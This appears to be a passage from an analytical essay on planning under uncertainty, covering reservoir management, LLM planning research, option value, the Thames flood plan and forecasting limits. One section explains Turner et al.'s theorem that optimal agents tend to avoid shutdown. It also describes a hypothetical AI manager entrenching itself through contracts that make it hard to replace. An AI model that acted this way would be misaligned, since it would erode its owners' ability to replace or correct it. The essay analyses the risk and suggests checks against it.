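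This works because the problem has several convenient features. The operator knows in advance that it will have to decide how much water to release and how much fuel to burn. The reservoir levels summarise nearly everything that matters about past decisions, and they are easy to measure. The rain doesn't depend on what the operator does, and Brazil can model it statistically using river records that go back to 1931. Costs also change smoothly with the amount of water, which gives the curve its shape.

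A company planning a decade ahead has few of these advantages. Its most important stocks may be its reputation and the skill of its staff, which it can't measure directly. Its rivals respond to what it does, and it has no ninety-year record of demand for a new product. Building a plant is also a yes-or-no decision, so its cost doesn't change smoothly. Later versions of the method can handle such decisions, but they need more computation. Cash, inventory and fuel are more like water in a reservoir, because the company can measure them and either use them now or save them.

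### Language models that choose one step at a time

Most language-model agents use neither of these methods. They read what has happened so far, reason about it in words and choose the next action. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that this method is greedy, because at each step the agent takes the action that looks best by some local measure, such as how plausible it seems, without accounting for later consequences. An early mistake then commits the agent to a path from which it rarely recovers.

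They support the argument with three mathematical propositions:

- For any fixed way of scoring actions that prefers one action to another, there is a possible world in which the preferred action earns nothing and the other leads to a reward of any size you like.
- Following several high-scoring sequences at once, a method called *beam search*, doesn't solve this. If the agent keeps *B* sequences, the world can contain *B* + 1 decoys that all score higher than the right first action, so the agent drops the right one immediately.
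- An agent that simulates what each action leads to can find the best result in worlds where every agent of the other two kinds gets nothing.

The proofs are correct about the worlds they construct, but each world is designed to make a particular score fail, and the proofs don't show how often real tasks resemble these worlds. A score that already reflected later rewards would choose well without any simulation, and the propositions don't rule out that training gives a model roughly such a score for the tasks it usually handles. The proof about simulation also requires slightly more than the "one-step lookahead" it describes, because it adds the reward for the action to the reward for the move after it. Counting only the immediate reward would give zero for both actions.

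An agent that looks a few steps ahead can miss rewards that lie a little further off, just as an agent that doesn't look ahead can. Wang and colleagues prove that in the worst case, an agent that looks *k* steps ahead in a task of *H* steps can miss the largest possible reward ⌊(*H* − 1) / (*k* + 1)⌋ times, where the brackets mean rounding down. With 40 quarterly decisions and a lookahead of three, the agent can miss nine such rewards.

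Their own method, FLARE, combines a language model with a tree search much like POMCP's. The model proposes a few actions at each point, and the program simulates where they lead, by default three steps ahead. The model then scores whole simulated sequences by comparing them, and the program passes each score back to the action that began the sequence. The agent takes only the first action before searching again.

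The researchers diagnosed the problem on two sets of questions that an agent answers by following links in a database, for instance from a film to its director to the director's birthplace. They used LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and planted "traps", which were first steps that looked good but didn't help the agent reach the answer. All the methods did about equally well when the researchers forced the agent to start correctly, and all of them failed when it was forced into a trap, so the first step accounted for most of the difference between methods.

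| Method | Fell into the trap at the first step | Recovered after a first mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one step at a time | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Simple lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% |

In the main tests, which added a third set of questions and larger models, FLARE raised average accuracy by 11 to 12 percentage points over choosing one step at a time. The small model with FLARE beat the much larger GPT-4o without it in five of six comparisons. FLARE also raised success on simulated household chores from 61.3% to 77.8%, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% on the same chores without FLARE's search. This suggests that training can provide much of the foresight that the search does.

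The question-answering tests are also far from planning under uncertainty. Every action had a predictable result, and the researchers made sure that the database contained a path to the answer. They chose this setting to separate poor choices from missing information, and they leave uncertain outcomes and hidden states for future work. The models are also old, and later ones reason for far longer before they act. Those models may simulate consequences as they reason, which these experiments didn't test. The results are good evidence that a weak model benefits from looking ahead, but they don't show that reasoning in words can never amount to planning.

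### Language models that supply the possibilities

A language model may be more useful for describing a problem than for solving it. Someone has to specify every state, action and probability before a POMDP solver can run, which is a lot of work. A language model can draft that description from ordinary text and leave the search to the solver.

The translation can lose the uncertainty, however. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), three language models wrote problem files for a standard planning program. The task was to find a coin in a nine-room building without knowing how the rooms connected. In some trials, the models received statistics such as "83% of the time, room 3 is to the west of room 8". The planning program accepts only definite facts, so when a model used a statistic, it wrote the connection down as certain. The models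 relied heavily on the statistics, especially those with high percentages.

A plan based on such a file has no branch for the other 17% of cases. In this game, the agent bumps into a wall and tries again. A company whose planning software turned "demand will probably be high" into "demand will be high" would build the large plant. The researchers gave the models only accurate statistics, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage inaccurate statistics would do.

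*Tru-POMDP* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2025) kept the probabilities. The system controls a simulated kitchen robot that receives vague instructions, such as to prepare the kitchen for a party, and can't see into closed cupboards. A language model proposes, in turn, which objects the person might want, where each should go, and where each hidden object might be now. It gives a confidence score to each possible set of objects and each possible hiding place. Each complete combination of these proposals is one hypothesis about the world, and the program multiplies the scores to get its weight.

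A solver then searches the tree of actions and observations, using all the hypotheses together. When the robot opens a cupboard, the program deletes every hypothesis that the contents contradict. If the remaining hypotheses have less than 30% of the original weight, the program prompts the language model for new ones that fit everything seen so far. The language model also writes the simple rule that the solver uses to finish its simulations. It does this once, in advance, so that the solver doesn't have to call it thousands of times during a search.

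Tang and colleagues tested the system on 300 tasks in five kitchens with up to 29 closed compartments. It succeeded more often than agents that relied on a language model alone, which completed at most about 40% of the tasks with three or more hidden objects. Removing any of the main parts lowered the success rate. When the robot planned for only the most likely hypothesis, it couldn't recover if that hypothesis was wrong. Success fell further when the language model was asked for complete hypotheses in a single request instead of one question at a time, which the researchers attribute to invented details. Success was lowest when they kept the hypotheses but had the language model choose the actions. Although it was good at suggesting where a cup might be, it had trouble working out which cupboard to open first.

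This division of labour would also suit a business plan, but multiplying the scores would be risky there because it assumes the unknowns are independent. That is roughly true of cups and plates in a kitchen, but high demand and high building costs can occur together, as in the building-code story. If each has a 30% chance, multiplying gives a 9% chance of both, but the true figure could be almost 30%. The kitchen tests also had perfect sensors and actions that always worked.

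### Outcomes nobody listed

A solver can consider only the possibilities in its description. Tang and colleagues compare their system with one that searches a fixed list of objects, and point out that the fixed-list system can never complete a task that needs an object missing from the list. More computing doesn't help. More evidence doesn't help either, because under Bayes' rule a state's new probability is proportional to its old one. A state that starts with zero probability, and that no other listed state can lead to, stays at zero whatever the agent sees.

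Brazil's reservoirs show how this can matter over years. The country had to ration electricity from June 2001 until early 2002. An official commission concluded that low rainfall alone didn't explain the shortage, and pointed to delays in building new power plants and transmission lines. A plan that branches on rainfall but treats the construction schedule as fixed has no branch for a late power station, even if it covers every drought on record.

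A language model can make the list longer, since its training text describes many more kinds of trouble than a planning team is likely to remember. Tang and colleagues' system can also extend its list during a task, but only after events have contradicted most of its hypotheses. By then it is replanning, which is too late for a firm that has already built the wrong plant.

An agent can look for gaps in its list before they matter by testing its assumptions. Fang and Ke gave language-model agents a simulated robot arm that always landed a fixed distance from where they sent it. Most agents assumed that the arm worked and kept revising their plans. Fang and Ke prompted their own agent to make test movements and compare the results with its commands. In their most favourable case, this agent succeeded in 80% of trials and the best alternative in 6%. With a different model, the figures were 22%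 and 12%, and on a task that involved stacking several blocks, the tests brought no benefit. The agent must also be able to test the assumption without much expense or effort. A firm can test demand for a new product by selling it in one town, but it has no similar way to test its assumptions about the next decade's trade policy.

The planner can also reserve some probability for an "anything else" branch. Suppose it gives this branch 5%, and then something happens that had a 1% chance under the listed possibilities but, by a rough guess, a 50% chance under an unlisted one. Bayes' rule raises the branch from 5% to about 72%. The agent then has good reason to stop trusting its plan, even though it doesn't yet know what has gone wrong. Preparing a response in advance is harder, because the planner can't calculate the best action for a situation it hasn't described. It can only provide things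 useful in many situations, such as cash, spare capacity and contracts it can leave early.

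## Deciding what to commit to and which options to keep open

Cash, spare capacity and contracts with an exit clause all cost money to hold, so a planner can't keep every option it might want. It has to decide which choices to make now and how much it would pay to postpone the others. In the 1970s, economists studying whether to develop wild land found a way to put a price on keeping a choice open.

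### What waiting is worth

In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry considered wilderness that a government can develop at any time but never restore. Suppose a dam built in a valley today would be worth 100 million. The valley left wild is worth either 20 million or 160 million, with equal chances, and studies will show which in ten years. The wild valley is worth 90 million on average, so anyone who compares averages will build the dam.

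If the government waits for the studies, it will build only if the valley turns out to be worth 20 million. A dam built ten years late is still worth 80 million. Waiting therefore yields either 80 or 160 million, an average of 120 million, which beats building today.

Leaving the valley alone is worth 90 million to a government that expects to learn nothing, and 120 million to one that expects to learn the studies' results. The difference of 30 million is the option value of waiting. Economists often call it *quasi-option value*, because they had already used "option value" for something that depends on people disliking risk. The 30 million doesn't depend on that, because this government compares only averages.

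The OECD, a policy organisation of mostly rich countries, lists three conditions for quasi-option value: the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible, and there is a chance to learn more. The 30 million disappears if any of these conditions is not met. For example, if the government could remove the dam and restore the valley at no cost, it would build now and remove the dam later if the studies favoured the valley.

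Option value is closely related to the value of information, but the two can differ. The studies are worth only 20 million to the government, because without them it would build the dam and get 100 million. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that the two are distinct but that one sets a limit on the other. He also found that some of the conclusions change when the choice is not all or nothing, as when a firm can start with a small plant.

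Waiting is not always the careful choice. The OECD notes that spending can be as irreversible as damage, as with fishing fleets, since few other industries can use a trawler. But if a fishery waits too long to limit its catch, the fish may not come back. When both acting and waiting can do permanent harm, a planner has to compare the two losses, and option value may favour acting early.

### When the news may be wrong

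In the plant example, the firm learned for certain in year 3 whether demand was high or low. Suppose instead that it sees only early orders, which correctly indicate the level of demand with probability *q*. The firm builds the small plant and expands if the orders look strong.

| Demand | Early orders | What the firm does | Profit (millions) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Strong | Expands | 110 | *q*/2 |
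| High | Weak | Stays small | 60 | (1 − *q*)/2 |
| Low | Weak | Stays small | 20 | *q*/2 |
| Low | Strong | Expands | −40 | (1 − *q*)/2 |

Multiplying each profit by its probability and adding the results gives the plan an expected value of 10 + 55*q* million. With perfect news the plan is worth 65 million, as before. The plan beats the large plant's 45 million only when *q* is above about 0.64. At a *q* of 0.8 it is worth 54 million, so the right to expand is worth at most 9 million, down from 20 million. If the owner of the neighbouring land wants 12 million to keep it free for three years, the firm should refuse and build the large plant.

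News can be reliable enough to act on but not reliable enough to justify waiting for it. After strong orders, expanding gains the firm 50 million with probability *q* and loses it 60 million otherwise, so expanding pays on average whenever *q* is above about 0.55. If orders are right 60% of the time, a firm that already has a small plant should therefore expand only if orders are strong. But it would have done better on average to build the large plant at the start.

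The firm also has to estimate *q*. If early orders gave the right signal in eight of its last ten product launches, *q* could plausibly be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.97. The plan's value rises linearly with *q*, so the firm needs only its average estimate. If it considered every value of *q* equally likely before those launches, that average is now 0.75. The plan is then worth about 51 million, and the firm should still build small. But if the firm overestimates *q*, it may overpay for the option to expand. A firm that assumes early orders are always right might pay 15 million for the neighbouring land. If *q* is really 0.8, it ends up 6 million worse off on average than if it had built the large plant.

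The firm could also build nothing until year 3 and then choose the right size. With perfect news it would make 120 million or 20 million, an average of 70 million, minus the cost of missing three years of sales. That beats the small plant only if the missed sales cost less than 5 million. A small plant is usually the better way to wait, because it earns money in the meantime.

### Reasons to commit early

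Building in stages usually costs more. The large plant costs 100 million, while a small plant and its expansion cost 110 million. If the expansion costs *c* million instead of 60 million, the staged plan is worth 40 + 55*q* − *c*/2 million. The more the expansion costs, the more reliable the news must be for staging to be worthwhile. With perfect news the firm can pay up to 100 million for the expansion, but with a *q* of 0.8 the limit is 78 million. The large plant then becomes the better choice if the expansion cost rises by more than 30%.

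Commitment can also change what other people do. Suppose a rival will enter the market if it sees a small plant but not if it sees a large one, and that its entry would cost the firm 50 million when demand is high. The contingent plan is then worth 40 million even with perfect news, while the large plant is still worth 45 million. The large plant keeps the rival out because the firm can't undo it; a rival would take little notice of capacity that the firm could sell next month. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that giving up the freedom to back down can strengthen one's position. Suppliers and skilled staff may also respond to commitment, since they have more reason to invest in a firm that clearly intends to stay.

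A firm also pays for the options it never uses. Suppose it holds ten options that cost 2 million each, and each has a one-in-ten chance of saving 15 million. Each option is worth 1.5 million on average, so the firm loses an average of 5 million on the ten together, though it could defend any one of them as prudent. Options that cover the same event also overlap. Once the firm has the right to expand its plant, a contract to buy extra output from another producer adds little.

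An AI agent could easily accumulate too many options, because a language model can quickly produce a plausible story in which any option saves the company. The agent needs to estimate how likely each story is and how much the option would save, then compare the expected savings with the cost of holding the option. If the expected savings are roughly 1.5 million and the cost is 2 million, keeping the option is harder to justify than it would be with only the story to go on.

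### A flood plan that runs to 2100

London's flood defences have followed a plan of this kind since 2012, when the Environment Agency, the public body that manages flood risk in England, published it with its partners. The plan covers the Thames estuary to the end of the century and beyond. *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the agency's review of the first decade, describes 330 kilometres of walls, gates and embankments that protect 1.42 million people. The main defence is the Thames Barrier, a set of gates across the river in east London that the agency closes against storm tides.

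The Thames plan sets out several *pathways*, each a possible sequence of works, with rules for switching between them. It does this because nobody knows how fast the sea will rise, and a fixed plan would have to assume one rate. Within a pathway, the agency keeps the planned heights of the defences and changes only the dates by which it must reach them. The original dates were 2040 for raising defences downstream of the barrier, 2065 for those upstream, and 2070 for upgrading or replacing the barrier. The agency brings the dates forward if the sea rises faster than expected, and it can switch to another pathway if projections change a great deal.

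A plan like this needs *trigger points*, measurable conditions under which planners start the next step. The agency limits closures of the barrier to an average of 50 a year, because each closure takes time away from maintenance and disrupts shipping. By 2021 it had closed nearly 200 times in almost 40 years, about five times a year. The agency uses the projected height of spring tides, the highest of the regular tides, to predict when closures will reach the limit.

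Planners must act well before they reach a limit if the remedy takes a long time. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* sets 2040 as the deadline for deciding what to do about the barrier and 2070 as the deadline for having the chosen solution in place, which leaves thirty years for the work. If faster sea level rise brought the second deadline forward to 2060, and the work still took thirty years, the agency would have to decide by 2030.

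The same calculation can show that an option is worthless. Suppose expansion in the plant example takes two years and a rival will take the extra customers by the end of year 4. The firm must then decide by the end of year 2, before the news arrives.

For the barrier, *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) lists four options: improve it, improve it and add places to store floodwater, build a new barrier, or build one with locks. A barrier with locks could close for ordinary high tides as well as storms, so the Environment Agency wouldn't need to raise the defences upstream. Some of these options need land, and building houses on that land would rule them out. The agency's *Aims and objectives* therefore includes a strategy for securing land to keep future options viable. According to BBC News' *Thames flood defences must be raised sooner, says Environment Agency*, the updated plan also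 calls for new riverside developments to allow for future defences, and for local planning rules to include this by 2030.

Every five years the Environment Agency checks ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defences and the number of people at risk, and every ten years it updates the whole plan. The first full update moved the deadline for raising the upstream defences from 2065 to 2050 and the deadline for deciding the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040, according to the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The date for the downstream defences stayed at 2040, but the agency now allows 10 to 15 years to plan that work instead of five. Planning must therefore start between 2025 and 2030 instead of in 2035, which gives the agency five to ten fewer years to learn before it starts.

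This is good evidence that an organisation can maintain a branching plan for more than a decade and change it when new data arrive, but much weaker evidence that the plan saves money. The agency has changed dates but hasn't yet made the biggest choice, and nobody can manage the same estuary under a fixed plan for comparison. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost from 2023 to 2100 at £16.2 billion, about 50% more than the 2012 estimate, partly because of inflation and partly because the defences are wearing out faster than expected.

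Sea level is also an unusually convenient signal. It rose by about 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018, so gauges can follow it closely, and at that rate it would rise only about 11 centimetres in the thirty years a new barrier might take. River flow, another of the ten indicators, is less helpful because it varies so much naturally that the agency can't yet tell whether its apparent increase will last.

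The policy adviser weeatquince (2021) found in *A practical guide to long-term planning* that governments and businesses rarely set targets more than about thirty years ahead. Adaptive plans like the one for the Thames sometimes look further, but few organisations use them. An AI agent might run them more easily than people do, because it could check hundreds of indicators every day and would remember why somebody reserved a piece of land in 2012.

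### How language models commit

Huang and colleagues compared two ways for language models to plan when facts are missing. The models had to find a coin in a nine-room building. A cautious agent uses only what it has been told or has seen. It plans as far as the next unexplored room, looks around and then plans again. An assumption-based agent is a typical replanner. It guesses every missing fact and follows a complete plan until an action fails.

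They tested three models on 100 coin problems and 100 household problems. In the household problems, the agent had to find an object and move it to another room, and one model tried only ten of these. In some coin trials, the assumption-based agents also received accurate statistics about how the rooms usually connect. The table gives averages across the three models on the coin problems when the models chose the actions themselves.

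| Way of planning | Problems solved | Failed attempts per problem | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 100% | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Assumption-based, no statistics | 99% | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Assumption-based, with statistics | 100% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Assumption-based at first, cautious after failures, with statistics | 100% | 1.1 | 2.9 |

All four methods solved nearly every problem, so the choice depends on how bad a failed attempt is compared with a model call. Without statistics, an assumption-based agent makes about 0.6 fewer model calls per problem and about 2.8 more failed attempts, which is worthwhile only if a failed attempt is less than a fifth as bad as a call. With statistics, it makes about 1.8 fewer calls and 1.5 more failed attempts, so it can be worthwhile even if a failed attempt is slightly worse than a call. On longer routes, the cautious agents needed more calls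 and the assumption-based agents failed more often, so the choice matters more as plans get longer.

The saving of about 40% with statistics partly reflects better information, because Huang and colleagues never gave the statistics to the cautious agents. They counted any use of statistics as a form of commitment. When neither agent had statistics, the saving was only about 13%.

The household problems gave a similar result when the models chose actions directly. When the models instead wrote problem files for a planning program, the two that attempted all 100 problems solved 26% to 75% of them, and the cautious versions failed more often than the assumption-based ones. Caution helped little when a model couldn't describe its situation correctly. In the coin game, for example, one model often failed because its file still put the agent in its starting room.

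One of the models that wrote problem files tended to record likely connections as certain. It contradicted what it already knew about connections more often with statistics (0.79 times per problem) than without them (0.47). In some cases it put back a connection that was likely according to the statistics, even though it had already seen that the connection wasn't there. A firm whose agent did this might still expect high demand after weak orders had come in.

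A cautious agent stops planning where its knowledge ends, and an assumption-based agent guesses and carries on, but neither makes a contingent plan for what to do if it finds a wall. The coin game also doesn't involve option value, because walking into a wall doesn't rule out any later choices. Huang and colleagues recommend assumptions where mistakes are easy to undo, as in browsing a familiar website, and caution where they aren't, as in running a laboratory procedure. They haven't tested that advice in either setting.

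An agent can be cautious about facts without keeping its options open. If it acts only on what it has seen but never considers what a step rules out, it may still take a step that it can't reverse. The firm's managers could know the exact price of a large plant and still give up the chance to choose its size later.

### When keeping options open becomes acquiring power

Money, land and influence are useful in nearly every future, while the right to expand a plant is useful in only one kind. An agent therefore has reason to gather such general resources even when it doesn't know what it will face or what it will want. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) expresses this idea as a number. One of its examples is the board game Othello, whose players improved greatly when they learned to value mobility, the number of moves open to them. Everything else being equal, a player with more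 moves is better off, even before working out which one to make.

They define an agent's *empowerment* as the most information that its next *n* actions could carry to its own sensors:

𝔈 = max over *p*(*aⁿ*) of *I*(*Aⁿ*; *S*)

Here *Aⁿ* is the sequence of actions, *S* is what the agent senses afterwards, *I* is the information that each carries about the other, and the maximum is taken over every way of choosing the actions. If actions have predictable results, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different situations the agent can produce. A robot in the middle of a grid that can stay put or move in four directions has five possible results, or 2.3 bits. In a corner it has three, or 1.6 bits. If its actions don't change what it senses, its empowerment is zero.

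Counting options in this way ignores what they are worth. A firm with an empty field can still end up with no plant, a small plant or a large plant in year 3. Once it has built the small plant, only two of those outcomes remain possible, and once it has built the large one, only one does. An agent that maximised empowerment over those three years would therefore leave the field empty. The choice of *n* also matters, because *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) notes that short-term and long-term empowerment generally lead to different actions.

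The original formula also assumes that the agent chooses all its actions before seeing any results. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) shows how this can mislead an agent in a simulated grid. When the agent followed a fixed sequence of moves across the open middle, longer sequences made it more likely to be sent back to the start, so the original measure rated a narrow corridor in the corner highest. When the agent could react to what it saw, the measure grew with the square of the number of moves and was highest in the open middle. An agent that can't make contingent plans will therefore underrate the places where such plans would help it most.

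Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use a definition based on the value of options. An agent's power in a situation is, roughly, how well it could do from there on average across many possible goals:

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over *R* of [*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*R* is a reward function, which assigns a reward to each situation, and *V*\* is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect starting from situation *s*. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for already being there. Suppose the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent cares only about where it ends up. Its power is 1/2 if it can reach only one ending, 2/3 if it can choose between two, and 3/4 if it can choose among three.

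The plant example shows how their theorem works. The plant can end up small, enlarged or large. Suppose an observer who knows nothing about what the firm wants assigns three different values to these endings in every possible order. In four of the six orders, the best ending is small or enlarged, so the firm should start by building small. In the other two, it should build large. Building small is right for most goals simply because it can lead to two of the three endings.

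The theorem extends this count to more complicated worlds. Suppose one action leads to a set of long-run outcomes, another leads to a separate set, and the first set contains a copy of the second with the situations relabelled. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of the possible ways to shuffle its rewards among the situations favour the first action as favour the second. Shutdown is a single ending, while staying on usually leaves many, so Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents will tend to avoid shutdown. If there are 99 other endings and all 100 have different values, shutdown is best in only one shuffle in a hundred.

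The result holds only if the world has a finite number of situations, the agent sees them fully, and it acts optimally. This version of the theorem also applies to an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. Another version covers every discount factor, but it requires everything that can follow one action to include a copy of everything that can follow the other. With a discount factor of zero, the number of later endings makes no difference. The tendency to keep options open therefore applies mainly to agents with long planning horizons.

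More power isn't always better, even for an optimal agent. Turner and colleagues describe a world in which one action gives access to three endings, and the other leads more directly to two of them. The first action gives more power (3/4 compared with 2/3), but it is best for only a third of goals, because for the rest it is a slower route to the ending the agent wants.

The usual objection is that the theorem concerns optimal policies, and nobody trains an optimal agent. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, adding that most real tasks are only partly observable and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Shuffling rewards is also a poor model of how agents get their goals, because developers choose rewards on purpose and training shapes what the agent learns from them. For example, an agent trained on hour-long tasks may never have gained anything by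 avoiding shutdown.

These objections limit what the theorem can predict, but its main insight still holds. That insight requires only that some actions leave more endings open than others, not that an agent has anything like a human drive for power. If developers succeed in training agents to pursue results years away, those agents will also come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. Experiments are needed to determine how close current agents are.

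When an agent runs a firm, it matters whose options it keeps open. If it builds the small plant and leaves the expansion to the board, the board gains a choice. If it signs contracts that make it hard to replace, it gains options for itself but makes it harder for the board to choose another manager. Either action would raise the agent's score on a measure like empowerment if it expected to still be in charge in year 3, so an owner can't use the score to tell whether the agent is protecting the board's options or its own.

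A designer could require the agent to name the future that each option serves, the most the option is worth, and who could no longer act freely because of it. The right to expand passes this test easily because it serves the case of high demand and, with a *q* of 0.8, is worth no more than 9 million. The agent could not name a particular future for a cash reserve against events that nobody has listed. People would have to set the size of that reserve in advance, because an agent that set it could always justify a little more.

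## How far ahead prediction is possible

A cash reserve can cover some unforeseen events, but most of a long plan still depends on forecasts. Barak and Edelman argue that forecasts stop working too soon for AI to gain much from long-term strategy. They imagine two competing firms, one run by a person with help from AI engineers and AI advisers, and the other run by an AI. They expect the AI chief executive to have at most a modest advantage.

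Their argument has four steps:

1. Large social systems contain many people who are hard to predict, so the systems become unpredictable at some distance into the future.
2. Beyond that distance, greater skill adds little, because even the best forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb.
3. Strategies that rely on complex trees of moves and countermoves therefore lose much of their value.
4. So an AI's superior reasoning would help it little as a chief executive, compared with a person who has AI advisers.

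The *predictability limit* is how far ahead a forecaster can look before no available method beats a simple baseline, such as assuming that next year will be average. Barak and Edelman picture the forecaster's error growing the further ahead they look, until it levels off at the baseline's error. They call such systems "chaotic" mainly because small differences at the start can lead to large ones later. They acknowledge that they haven't proved their claims.

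They also think a board would find an AI adviser easier to trust than an AI chief executive. An adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the board could follow the reasoning and track the market share. An AI chief executive might be more like a chess program that sacrifices its queen after searching an enormous number of possible replies. The board would have to follow it blindly for years before seeing any benefit.

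The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make a related claim in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They think chance affects events such as elections so much that no forecaster can reduce errors below a certain minimum, and that trained people are already close to it. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform such people at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly when the people work in teams with simple software. Their prediction covers the next few months as well as the next decade, so it is easier to test.

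### How much time better information buys

Suppose a forecast starts with an error *e*, the error doubles every *T* days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches *E*. It then stays useful for

*T* × log₂(*E* / *e*) days.

If errors double every *T* days, making the starting error ten times smaller extends the forecast by about 3.3 × *T* days. That is about 17 days if errors double every five days, and just over three if they double every day. Extending the forecast by ten doubling times requires a starting measurement about a thousand times as accurate.

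Better measurements always extend how far ahead prediction is possible, though with diminishing returns, unless small errors grow faster than large ones. In that case there can be a fixed limit. For example, if the first tenfold improvement in measurement added four days, the next two, the next one, and so on, any number of improvements would add less than eight days in total. Many meteorologists believe the atmosphere behaves like this, because errors at the scale of a single cloud grow much faster than errors at the scale of a storm system.

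### Two weeks of weather

Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day weather forecasts at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this limit to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. More recent work has raised the limit only a little. Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that a tenfold cut in the errors in forecasts' starting conditions would extend useful forecasts to about 15 days in the middle latitudes.

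Vonich and Hakim challenged the limit using GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. They ran a forecast from the recorded state of the atmosphere and compared it with what happened. They then worked backwards to find small changes to the starting state that would have improved the forecast, and repeated the process many times. Across 732 starting times in 2020, the changes cut the error at ten days by an average of 86%. In 61 cases that they adjusted over a longer period, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

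No forecaster could have used these starting states, because finding them required knowing the following weeks' weather. Changing the starting state can also cancel out some of the model's later errors. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same states to another model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) then left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself. This reduced its error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got by adjusting the starting state. They are now less sure that the earlier result shows the atmosphere can be predicted further ahead than previously thought, because they may have fitted the forecasts too closely to particular weeks.

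*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) argues that the two-week limit applies to the complete state of the atmosphere, and that some parts of it stay predictable for longer. This is plausible, but the only demonstration so far used GraphCast. The ultimate limit for weather is therefore uncertain, but the practical limit today is still about two weeks.

### Decades of world affairs

There is much less evidence about social systems. In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser reports that he searched for past forecasts of ten years or more but learned little about how accurate such forecasts are. Many were too vague to check, few came with probabilities, and most had no baseline for comparison. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the best-known exercises went back to check the results. Arguments about long-range forecasting therefore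 rest mostly on anecdotes.

The best exception is *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). In 1988 and 1997, the researchers asked people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about changes to national borders. They chose things that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance.

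Each forecast's score is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a 90% forecast of something that doesn't happen scores 0.81. The table gives averages over all three periods.

| Topic | Experts | Non-experts | Always forecasting the overall frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
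| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.128 |

Experts and other well-educated people both beat the frequency baseline on nuclear weapons and on borders, even though nobody could have known the true frequencies in advance. The average of enough forecasters also beat a baseline at 25 years, so these questions are predictable at least that far ahead. Nuclear experts did much better than other well-educated people, but border experts did no better. As forecasts reached further ahead, errors grew 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

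Tetlock and colleagues found another hint that specialised knowledge helps less as forecasts reach further ahead. The best way to combine forecasts at 5 and 10 years was a method designed to draw out what different people knew, but a simple average did slightly better at 25 years. They suggest that forecasters' disagreements at 25 years may have been mostly due to random error.

The study is small, with only 13 participants in 1988, four of them nuclear experts, and 34 in 1997. They spent about a minute on each country. A forecaster could also score well by recognising that Pakistan was more likely than Sweden to become a nuclear power, without knowing when Pakistan would test a weapon. The ranking also depends on which rare events occur. Nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, while others put it at 13%. The experts scored better because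 no country used one, but a single nuclear attack would have reversed the result.

### Months of AI forecasting

In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said that its professional forecasters still outperformed AI but projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test, as *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports. On 5 September, an AI won Metaculus's seasonal tournament for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

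These results all concern the near future. The tournament's questions had answers by September, so its forecasts reached at most a few months ahead. ForecastBench dates from 2024, so none of its scores can cover forecasts much more than two years ahead. One developer turned $35 into $1.94 million on a prediction market in seven months, but stories about the biggest winner among many bettors overstate what a typical system can do.

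AI systems do make longer forecasts. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a system that gave a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Nobody will know for many years whether such forecasts are accurate. Developers can test a system on old questions by showing it only the information available at the time. But to test a ten-year forecast this way, they would need a model that had learned nothing about the past ten years, and today's models are trained on a great deal of text about those years.

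Planners also need conditional forecasts, such as what demand will be if a firm builds a plant. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts interviewed in the paper expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best humans.

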